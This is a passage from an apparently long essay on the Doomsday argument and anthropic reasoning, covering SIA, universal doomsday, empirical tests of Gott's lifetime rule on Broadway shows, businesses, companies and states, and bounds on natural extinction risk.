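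To test this, he imagines that intelligent beings also live inside every star. When the beings in our Sun discover humans, this counts 20 to 1 against Marochnik's theory, which implies that few stars have inhabited planets. When they learn that the Sun is in the special zone, the odds return to even. They have the same information we do and didn't need a special rule about observers, so we should presumably agree with them. Someone who rejects SIA can avoid the disagreement by putting humans and star-beings in one reference class. But their answer then depends on how many star-beings there are, which seems irrelevant to where planets form.

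This test doesn't help with theories that disagree about the size of the universe. Neal reaches no firm conclusion about those theories and doubts that we have any sound basis for assigning them priors. Alien life is also a difficult case. Brewer and colleagues find that Neal's method can make someone 99.9% sure, just from existing, that life arises on more than one in 1,000 suitable planets. Adding a random draw removes this conclusion but restores the 1/N factor from birth rank.

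An infinite universe is a bigger problem, because someone with your memories would then be certain to exist on every hypothesis, so their existence could not favour any of them. Neal suggests ignoring infinity for now. He roughly estimates that a human brain could hold more than 10^30,000,000,000 different sets of memories, so you should expect a duplicate of yourself only in a universe vastly larger than the part we can see. Ignoring infinity is a reasonable working rule, but Neal acknowledges that most current cosmological theories favour an infinite universe.

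### The presumptuous solipsist

The astronomer Brian Lacki rejects both the Doomsday argument and SIA. The title of his paper, *The Noonday Argument*, comes from a parable in which 109 billion people have been born so far. A teacher reasons that we are unlikely to live very near the middle of history, and so is 95% confident that the number of people still to be born is either below about 99 billion or above about 120 billion. This inference is as valid as Gott's 95% range, but it allows for trillions of future people, or none. Lacki concludes that large populations become improbable because of the factor of 1/N, which makes a hypothesis less probable the more observers (N) it contains, and not because we would hold a special place in them.

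He then applies this penalty to solipsism. Suppose you give it a prior of one in a billion. If roughly 100 billion people have really existed, a random draw had a one in 100 billion chance of picking you. If you are the only observer, the draw was certain to pick you. Combined with the prior, this makes the odds 100 to 1 in favour of solipsism. If the draw is over moments of experience instead of people, your own past selves count as other observers too. If a moment lasts 100 seconds and the average life over all of history lasted roughly ten years, the factor in favour of only this moment existing is about 3 × 10¹⁷.

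Lacki takes this as a reason to reject the penalty, but the objection works only if solipsism makes your exact experiences certain. A lone mind might just as well have imagined being the first human, or the 10⁵⁰th. If you divide solipsism into versions according to what the lone mind imagines, only a few fit your experience, and solipsism loses most or all of its advantage. Lacki himself recommends this division to people who accept the random draw. Defenders of the Doomsday argument can therefore avoid solipsism without giving up the 1/N for birth rank.

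His more important claim is that facts about the world should be treated separately from facts about your place in it. Every history with at least 117 billion humans contains exactly one 117-billionth person. If you learn that you are this person, you know where you are in history, but none of these histories becomes less likely.

An outside observer is in a different position. Suppose this observer picked a human at random from a complete record of our species, past and future, and drew number 117 billion. The observer can use the 1/N because the draw was a physical event with other possible outcomes, and a longer record would have had more of them. But this works only if the draw was certain to land on a human. If it could have missed our species, a longer human history would have made it more likely to land on a human, which cancels the effect of the 1/N, as in Caves's example of the shops.

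Lacki admits that his framework still has problems. In one of his versions of Sleeping Beauty, a long experiment becomes more likely whether she learns that it is Monday or that it is Tuesday. He also says that one of his rules has no entirely clear justification, "aside from the fact that it gives us the 'right' answers".

### If there are many civilisations

All these arguments can treat humanity as the only civilisation. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, ask what happens if there are many. They argue that the theory of inflation, which says that the early universe expanded extremely fast, implies an infinite universe where every physically possible history takes place somewhere. In such a universe, some civilisations like ours die out early, while others spread across their galaxies.

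For a finite example, suppose there are 1,000 civilisations, 500 with 200 billion members each and 500 with 200 trillion each. Almost everyone belongs to a long-lived civilisation. But each civilisation has exactly one 117-billionth member, so 500 of the people with your birth rank are in short-lived civilisations and 500 are in long-lived ones. The chance that yours is long-lived is therefore one half, the same as the share of civilisations that are long-lived. So the Doomsday argument about our own civilisation fails even without SIA.

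But we don't know what share of civilisations are long-lived, and our early birth rank is evidence about that. If half of them are long-lived, only about one observer in 500 is among the first 200 billion members of their civilisation. If only one civilisation in 1,000 is long-lived, about half of all observers are that early. Our position is 250 times as probable in the second case. Knobe and colleagues call this the "universal doomsday" argument. Its conclusion is that long-lived civilisations are rare throughout the universe, so ours probably won't be one of them.

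This version has different practical implications. Our birth rank is a reason to worry that solar systems in general contain more asteroids than we think, because that would shorten the lives of civilisations everywhere. It is no reason to worry more about the orbit of a particular asteroid, which affects only us. Similarly, if we were the only civilisation to have built Schwarz's doomsday device, our birth rank would be almost no evidence about the digit, but if every civilisation had built one, the digit would again almost certainly be even.

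The universal argument still depends on which observers you count, since civilisations outside your reference class would make no difference. In his earlier paper, Olum also found it strange that our prospects should depend on whether there are aliens too far away to ever affect us.

### How rare are long-lived civilisations?

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, calculate how bad this news is. In their model, a long-lived civilisation has R times as many members as a short-lived one, and f is the fraction of civilisations that are long-lived. The likelihood of finding yourself as early as we are is

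1 / (1 + f(R − 1)).

If every value of f from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, our civilisation has a 50% chance of being long-lived. Taking account of our early position lowers that chance to 1/ln R − 1/(R − 1), which is about 7% if R is a million and 5% if R is a billion. If there were only one civilisation, the same 50% prior would fall to about one in a million or one in a billion. The chance falls much less when there are many civilisations because it then shrinks roughly as 1/ln R instead of 1/R.

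The model is less forgiving if civilisations must survive several independent threats. If you know nothing about the fraction that survives each one, and R is a million, the formula gives:

| Number of threats | Chance of a long life before counting our early position | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.02% |

There may be threats that nobody has thought of yet, so Gerig and colleagues also suppose that half of all civilisations survive each threat but that the number of threats is unknown. They try two priors for that number. Under both, the expected number is about three, and our civilisation has a roughly 40% chance of a long life before we consider our early position. Under the first prior, the probability of a given number of threats falls off like a bell curve, and considering our early position lowers the chance of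 a long life to between 2% and 3%. Under the second, each number of threats is three quarters as likely as the number before it, and the chance falls to four in a million when R is a billion.

The difference comes from how much probability each prior gives to a large number of threats. If there are 20, only about one civilisation in a million survives them all, so a great many observers live as early as we do. Our early position is therefore strong evidence that there are 20 threats. The bell curve gives exactly 20 threats a prior of about one in 44 million, while the other prior gives it about one in 1,300. Few people have any view on which is closer to the truth, but the choice changes the answer by a factor of several thousand. A wider bell curve, with an expected number of threats of about six, also gives a chance of only a few in a million.

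Gerig and colleagues think that a few per cent is a reasonable result if the number of threats is small. They recommend that civilisations like ours put considerable resources into averting known threats and into space colonisation.

They disagree about SIA, and therefore about whether the argument works at all. A universe in which long-lived civilisations are common contains more observers, so SIA favours it by exactly as much as our early position counts against it. The two effects cancel in the universal argument, just as they did in the original one. Their paper only works out what follows if SIA is false. Even Olum, who defended SIA in 2000, seems to have had doubts about it by 2004, according to Neal.

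### What this means for our own civilisation

Suppose that a long-lived civilisation would have a million times as many members as a short-lived one, and that ordinary evidence gives ours an even chance of being long-lived. The positions then give very different answers:

| Position | Chance that our civilisation is long-lived |
|---|---|
| Random draw without SIA, one civilisation | 1 in a million |
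| Random draw without SIA, many civilisations, every value of f equally likely | 7% |
| SIA, Neal's method or Lacki's | 50% |

The 50% in the last row is just the prior. Anyone who holds one of these views has to use evidence about wars, pandemics, asteroids and the prospects for space travel to estimate how long humanity will last. That evidence may still be discouraging.

Our failure to detect other civilisations may also affect the result. SIA and Neal's method both favour theories on which many planets produce beings like us. If there are many such civilisations and we can't detect any, perhaps most are destroyed before they become detectable. Neal estimates the size of this effect with a simple model that includes factors such as the chance that a technological civilisation avoids destroying itself. For one such factor with a prior mean of 11.1%, accounting for the lack of detections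 lowers the mean to between 8.9% and 9.7%, depending on how easily other species could have interfered with us. This reduction is much milder than the Doomsday shift, and it depends on our having detected no other civilisations, which a single signal could change.

The dispute is hard to settle because the two sides agree whenever all the observers exist. If God tossed the coin many times, about half the people in rooms 1 to 10 would be there after heads, so anyone in those rooms who bet on heads at odds of 99 to 1 would lose money. Olum thinks this shows the Doomsday argument's reasoning is wrong. Leslie replies that with only one toss, we shouldn't judge a probability by which bets would pay over endless repetitions. We can't rerun human history to find out who is right, so philosophers mostly compare how absurd each view's consequences are, and they disagree about which view does worse.

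*Against Self-Location* (2024) considers the possibility that no way of assigning these probabilities is rationally compelling. If so, reasonable people would not have to follow the self-sampling assumption as a general rule. It would still apply in everyday cases, such as treating yourself as a random driver when you estimate how fast the lanes of a motorway are moving, because you can check the answer by watching the traffic. The Doomsday argument would be optional, since it would not be a mistake either to treat your birth rank as a random draw or to refuse to.

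## Do real lifetimes follow the rule?

On 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared in *Nature*, Gott looked up the 44 plays and musicals listed in *The New Yorker* and phoned each theatre to ask when its show had opened. He used his rule to give each show a 95% range for how much longer it would run. When *How to Predict Everything* (Ferris, 1999) described the experiment, 36 had closed, all within their ranges. By 2016, according to Ord, 42 had closed and the rule still had no failures.

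Gott gives the ages and outcomes of two of these shows, and the blog Farnam Street quotes Ferris on two more, "Marisol" and "Cats". The table fills in the remaining ranges from the rule, and adds the date when "Cats" closed, in September 2000:

| Show | Age in May 1993 | 95% range for its future | Actual future |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marisol" | 7 days | 4 hours to 39 weeks | 10 days |
| "Kiss of the Spider Woman" | 24 days | 15 hours to 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
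| "The Will Rogers Follies" | 2.1 years | 19 days to 81 years | 101 days |
| "Cats" | 10.6 years | 100 days to 414 years | 7.3 years |

"Kiss of the Spider Woman" ran for another 32 times its age, fairly close to the rule's limit of 39. The other three were not close to breaking the rule.

### What a perfect score is worth

If each range has a 95% chance of being right, about two of the 42 would be expected to fail, and there is a 12% chance that none would. The result therefore fits the rule. But on Caves's analysis, a high success rate is evidence only that Gott phoned the theatres on an ordinary day, not that the rule gives good odds for a show whose age you know.

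Gott's results for other things illustrate this. In 1996 he checked his ranges against actuarial tables for the world's population, and Ord reports that 96% of people could expect to die within their predicted range. That is as good as the success rate for the shows, yet the rule is a poor guide to how long a person of known age has left. Gott also made forecasts for the 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared. About 94% of these were right, assuming that none of the few leaders still in office in 2016 will stay there past the age of 100.

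Sober's 2003 *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* compares Gott's test to testing a coin for fairness by tossing it 100 times and checking whether it lands heads between 1 and 99 times. A fair coin will pass, but so will most unfair ones. Sober recommends looking at the rule's more specific predictions. For example, one in 40 repressive regimes that reach age 50 should last more than another 1,950 years, and one in 40 barriers like the Berlin Wall that reach age eight should last more than another 312. Sober expects the true proportions to be far lower, which seems likely, although he doesn't count any regimes or barriers.

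By the start of 2002, 38 of Gott's shows had closed, and an anonymous referee of Sober's paper worked out how far through its run each had been in May 1993. Twenty were in the first half and 18 in the second, and the shows were spread fairly evenly across finer divisions too. The shows therefore passed a more demanding test than the 95% range. Sober's suggestion that Broadway shows may therefore last longer the older they are doesn't follow, because a random visit to a dog or a person is also equally likely to fall anywhere in its life. Testing the suggestion requires comparing old shows with new ones.

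### Olum's explanation

Olum collected the running times of Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990. The most common runs lasted about 50 to 100 days, and longer runs were increasingly rare. Under Gott's vague prior, runs of one to two days should have been as common as runs of 100 to 200 days or 1,000 to 2,000 days.

The vague prior is therefore wrong for Broadway. Gott's derivation also ignores that long-running shows are more likely to be on when you look. Olum explains the rule's success by arguing that these two mistakes partly cancel. For runs longer than about 100 days, excluding a few very long ones, the probability density of a running time T falls roughly as 1/T^1.7. The rule would be exactly right if the density fell as 1/T². On Olum's curve, an established show has about a 62% chance of running for as long again, which is not far from the rule's 50%.

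The rule does much worse for new shows. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days, but the figure from Olum's data is 78%. (Olum writes 44 days, but the calculation uses four.) The chance of a longer run is therefore 22%, about nine times the rule's 2.5%. Few of Gott's 44 shows were that new, so this error could not have lowered his score much.

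### Sober's test of the random draw

Sober also tries to test the random-draw assumption in the Carter-Leslie argument. He joined the American Numismatic Association as a child and the American Philosophical Association as an adult. He argues that if he joined each organisation at a random point in its lifetime, he should tend to have joined short-lived organisations earlier in their lives. So if two existing organisations are the same age, the one he joined first should tend to close first. Sober thinks organisations, cities and magazines obviously show no such pattern, and concludes that this counts against the assumption.

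But the random draw doesn't predict this pattern. Suppose you have joined two societies that both opened 50 years ago, and one will last 100 years in total and the other 1,000. For each society, a random joining date that falls in the first 50 years is equally likely to fall in any of them, so you are as likely to have joined the long-lived society first as the short-lived one. The draw does make you more likely to join the short-lived society within its first 50 years, with a chance of one in two instead of one in 20. Sober's test removes that difference by considering only organisations that he has already joined and that still exist.

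Sober also objects that no process assigns people their dates of birth at random, but defenders of the self-sampling assumption take it to describe our ignorance rather than such a process. If they are right, records of how long organisations lasted can neither refute the assumption nor support it, even where its predictions succeeded.

### Three kinds of ageing

A thing's hazard rate can fall with age, as Lindy's law requires, stay constant, or rise. If it is constant, age doesn't help predict how much longer the thing will last. If it rises, older things tend to have less time left. Ecologists sort animals and plants in this way, and Ord's examples of a falling rate include many insects, frogs and grasses, which produce huge numbers of young, most of which die early.

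Gott's rule requires the rate at which things end to fall in inverse proportion to their age, so that the chance of lasting as long again is always one half.

Businesses provide the best test, because governments count them. An establishment is a single place of business, such as a shop or a factory. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) follows all 569,419 establishments that opened in the United States around that date. About 20% closed in the first year, but only 4% of those that reached their 22nd birthday closed in the year after it. The hazard rate clearly fell, but the rule's numbers are still wrong:

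| Age of establishment | Share that lasted as long again | Median remaining life | Median under Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 86% | 6½ years | 1 year |
| 5 years | 68% | 10½ years | 5 years |
| 8 years | 63% | 13½ years | 8 years |

At each of these ages, the median remaining life is about five and a half years longer than the rule predicts. The difference matters most for young businesses. The rule gives a one-year-old establishment a 5% chance of reaching the age of 20, but 26% of them did. A lender who used the rule to assess new businesses would turn away many good customers.

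Winnowing may explain the falling rate, but differences between industries can't fully explain it. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for establishments that opened in 2013 show the largest drop in the first year in nearly every industry, even though half of the farming, forestry and fishing businesses survived ten years and only a quarter of those in mining, oil and gas did. The exception was mining, oil and gas, where the worst year was the third, for reasons that had little to do with the establishments' age. Oil prices had collapsed, and 23% of the remaining establishments closed between March 2015 and March 2016.

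### Companies on the stock market

Large companies show a different pattern. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They found a roughly constant hazard rate and a half-life of about ten years, whatever a company's age or line of business. If that is right, a 40-year-old listed company has about a 6% chance of lasting another 40 years, compared with 50% under Gott's rule.

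The two findings are compatible because the samples are so different. Daepp and colleagues date a company's birth from the first sales it reports in a financial database, not from its founding. By then it has usually survived the years in which most new businesses fail, and has raised money by selling shares. They also count a company as dead when it stops reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of these deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together caused only 8%. Someone who wants to know whether a company's products will still be on sale in ten years needs a different definition of death.

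Thousands of the companies were still alive in 2009, so nobody knew their full lifetimes. Leaving them out gives a half-life of only seven years, because it removes many of the longest-lived companies. Daepp and colleagues instead used standard methods of survival analysis, which count such a company as having lasted at least as long as the records show. These methods gave half-lives of 10.5 to 12 years. The database also has a bias toward longer lifetimes. It contains almost no deaths before 1975, probably because it left out companies that had already disappeared. Restricting the analysis to later years changed the half-life by less than two years.

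A constant rate can't hold for ever, though. At 10% a year, fewer than one company in 20,000 would reach the age of 100. Even if the world had 100 million companies, probably none would reach 200. But several companies in Japan and Europe are older than that, and the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi lasted from 578 until 2006. Such companies must have had much lower hazard rates than the average listed company, as you would expect if companies varied in durability and a few were exceptionally durable.

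Richmond and Roehner (2022), in *On the Mortality of Companies*, conclude that companies age much as humans do, with a hazard rate that falls until they are 20 or 30 years old and then rises exponentially. They base the fall on large samples of American start-ups, but the rise on just 53 companies that were in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, in 1984 and had disappeared from it by 2021. Companies had to survive until 1984 to be included, so the sample favours long-lived ones and contains too few that died young. This alone can make a constant hazard rate look like a rising one. Their curve also implies a maximum lifetime of 283 years, which Kongo Gumi exceeded by more than a thousand years.

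### Empires, states and emperors

In 2011 Samuel Arbesman analysed the lifetimes of 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. The lifetimes fit a constant hazard rate, meaning that an empire's chance of collapsing in a given year did not depend on its age.

In 2023, Marten Scheffer and colleagues analysed two larger databases of premodern states and reached a different conclusion. The risk that a state would end rose over its first two centuries and then stayed high, according to the website Resilience. For states less than 200 years old, this is the opposite of Lindy's law.

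A sample of 41 could miss a moderate rise in the hazard rate, so the larger study probably deserves more weight. But both studies' results depend on which states left records. A state that collapsed after five years is less likely to appear in a database than one that lasted for centuries. If many short-lived states are missing, the risk to young states will look lower than it was, and the hazard rate will appear to rise even if it was constant. The results also depend on how a state's end is defined, since a new dynasty might count as a new state in one database and as a continuation of the old one in another.

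The reigns of China's emperors have fairly clear beginnings and ends. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found that reigns between 221 BCE and 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. The length of a reign so far did not help predict how much longer it would last, even though the emperors became more likely to die as they aged.

The species record is similarly mixed. Sober cites the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who proposed in 1973 that within a given group, a genus or family is equally likely to die out whatever its age. But in a mixture of such groups, as in Ord's mixture of isotopes, the extinction rate can still fall with age. A species' age can therefore help predict how long it will last, but perhaps only for someone who doesn't know which group it belongs to.

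| What the study counted | Size or period | Hazard rate with age |
|---|---|---|
| Broadway shows (Olum) | Opened 1970–1990 | Falls for runs over about 100 days |
| US establishments (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 569,419 | Falls from 20% to 4% a year |
| Listed companies (Daepp and colleagues) | 26,561 | Roughly constant |
| Ancient empires (Arbesman) | 41 | Constant |
| Chinese reigns (Haywood and colleagues) | 221 BCE–1911 CE | Constant |
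| Premodern states (Scheffer and colleagues) | Two databases | Rises for two centuries, then levels off |

Nobody seems to have compiled a comparable record for technologies, and it would be hard to do because technologies rarely have a clear end. People still make candles, sailing boats and vinyl records. Vinyl had lost most of its users by the end of the 1990s, so it has ended only if losing most users counts as an end. Lists of old technologies still in use, such as the chair and the wheel, don't help because they leave out everything that failed. Single cases don't help much either. The World Wide Web was about 16 years old in 2007, so under Gott's rule it had an even chance of lasting until 2023. It did, but both outcomes were equally likely under the rule.

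### How high could the natural risk of extinction be?

Humanity has only one lifetime and it isn't over, so nobody can plot its hazard rate against age. But our survival so far is evidence that the rate has not been very high. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used this to set an upper bound on the risk of extinction from natural causes. The bound covers known causes, such as asteroids, volcanoes and diseases, as well as any that nobody has identified.

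If the risk is the same every year and equal to μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Our species is at least 200,000 years old, which gives:

| Natural extinction risk per year | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider an extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year practically ruled out, because we would have to be extremely lucky to have survived this long at that risk. They think the risk is probably below 1 in 87,000. That second bound falls to 1 in 870,000 if you use the two million years for which the genus *Homo* has existed. The lower bound may be too low, however, because a genus can survive the extinction of most of its species, as ours did when the Neanderthals died out.

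The percentages in the table are likelihoods, so we still need a prior to work out the probability that the risk has a given value. But the prior matters much less here than for Gott's rule, because only someone who was almost certain beforehand that the risk was 1 in 14,000 could still believe it after seeing the record.

Gott's rule uses the same 200,000 years and gives a similar risk for the coming year, about 1 in 200,000. But while Gott's rule and the birth-rank argument set limits on how long humanity will last or how many people will be born, the survival record puts a limit only on how dangerous nature has been, so it is consistent with a natural risk of zero and a future of billions of years.

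### Only survivors can ask

Humanity's survival so far could be worthless as evidence about its risk of extinction. Only a species that has survived can look back at its record, so we would find that we had survived however high the risk was.

The length of the record is still informative, however. If many species like ours arose at a steady rate, and each faced a 1 in 14,000 risk of extinction a year, the species alive at any time would be about 14,000 years old on average. Fewer than one in a million would be older than 200,000 years. Nearly all members of these species would therefore find a short record if they looked.

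This reply fails if no species can ask the question until it is about 200,000 years old. Every species that asked would then have a long record, whether it had been safe or very lucky. This is a real possibility, since our own species has had writing for only about 5,000 years. But if writing could easily have appeared after 50,000 years, a high risk would mean that most species able to ask had developed writing early, and our late start would be evidence that the risk is low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this kind of bias and concluded that it was unlikely to affect their bounds much.

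They also compared the bounds with evidence from other species. Extinct mammals left fossils whether or not our own species was lucky, so this evidence is much less open to this objection. Gott's figure of two million years for the average mammal species implies an extinction risk of about 1 in two million a year, well below all the bounds.

### Why the bound leaves out new risks

The bound covers only dangers that existed throughout the period on record. Our ancestors survived 200,000 years of asteroids and volcanoes, but nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore offer no similar reassurance about risks that humans create.

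You can apply the same calculation to nuclear weapons, but the result is almost useless. With a 1 in 35 chance of extinction each year, humanity would have had about a 10% chance of surviving the 81 years they have existed, so 1 in 35 is the equivalent of the 1 in 87,000 bound for natural risks. At that rate, our chance of surviving another century would be only about 5%. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but the reasons come from studying the weapons and their effects, because the record is too short to rule it out.

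Olum thinks humanity is most at risk while it can destroy itself but lacks good safeguards. If it survives that period, he thinks it will probably colonise the galaxy and last for a very long time. A sensible forecast would then have two peaks, one for an early end and one for an extremely long future, with little in between. Gott's rule can't produce such a forecast at any age, because its curve peaks at the present and falls smoothly from there.
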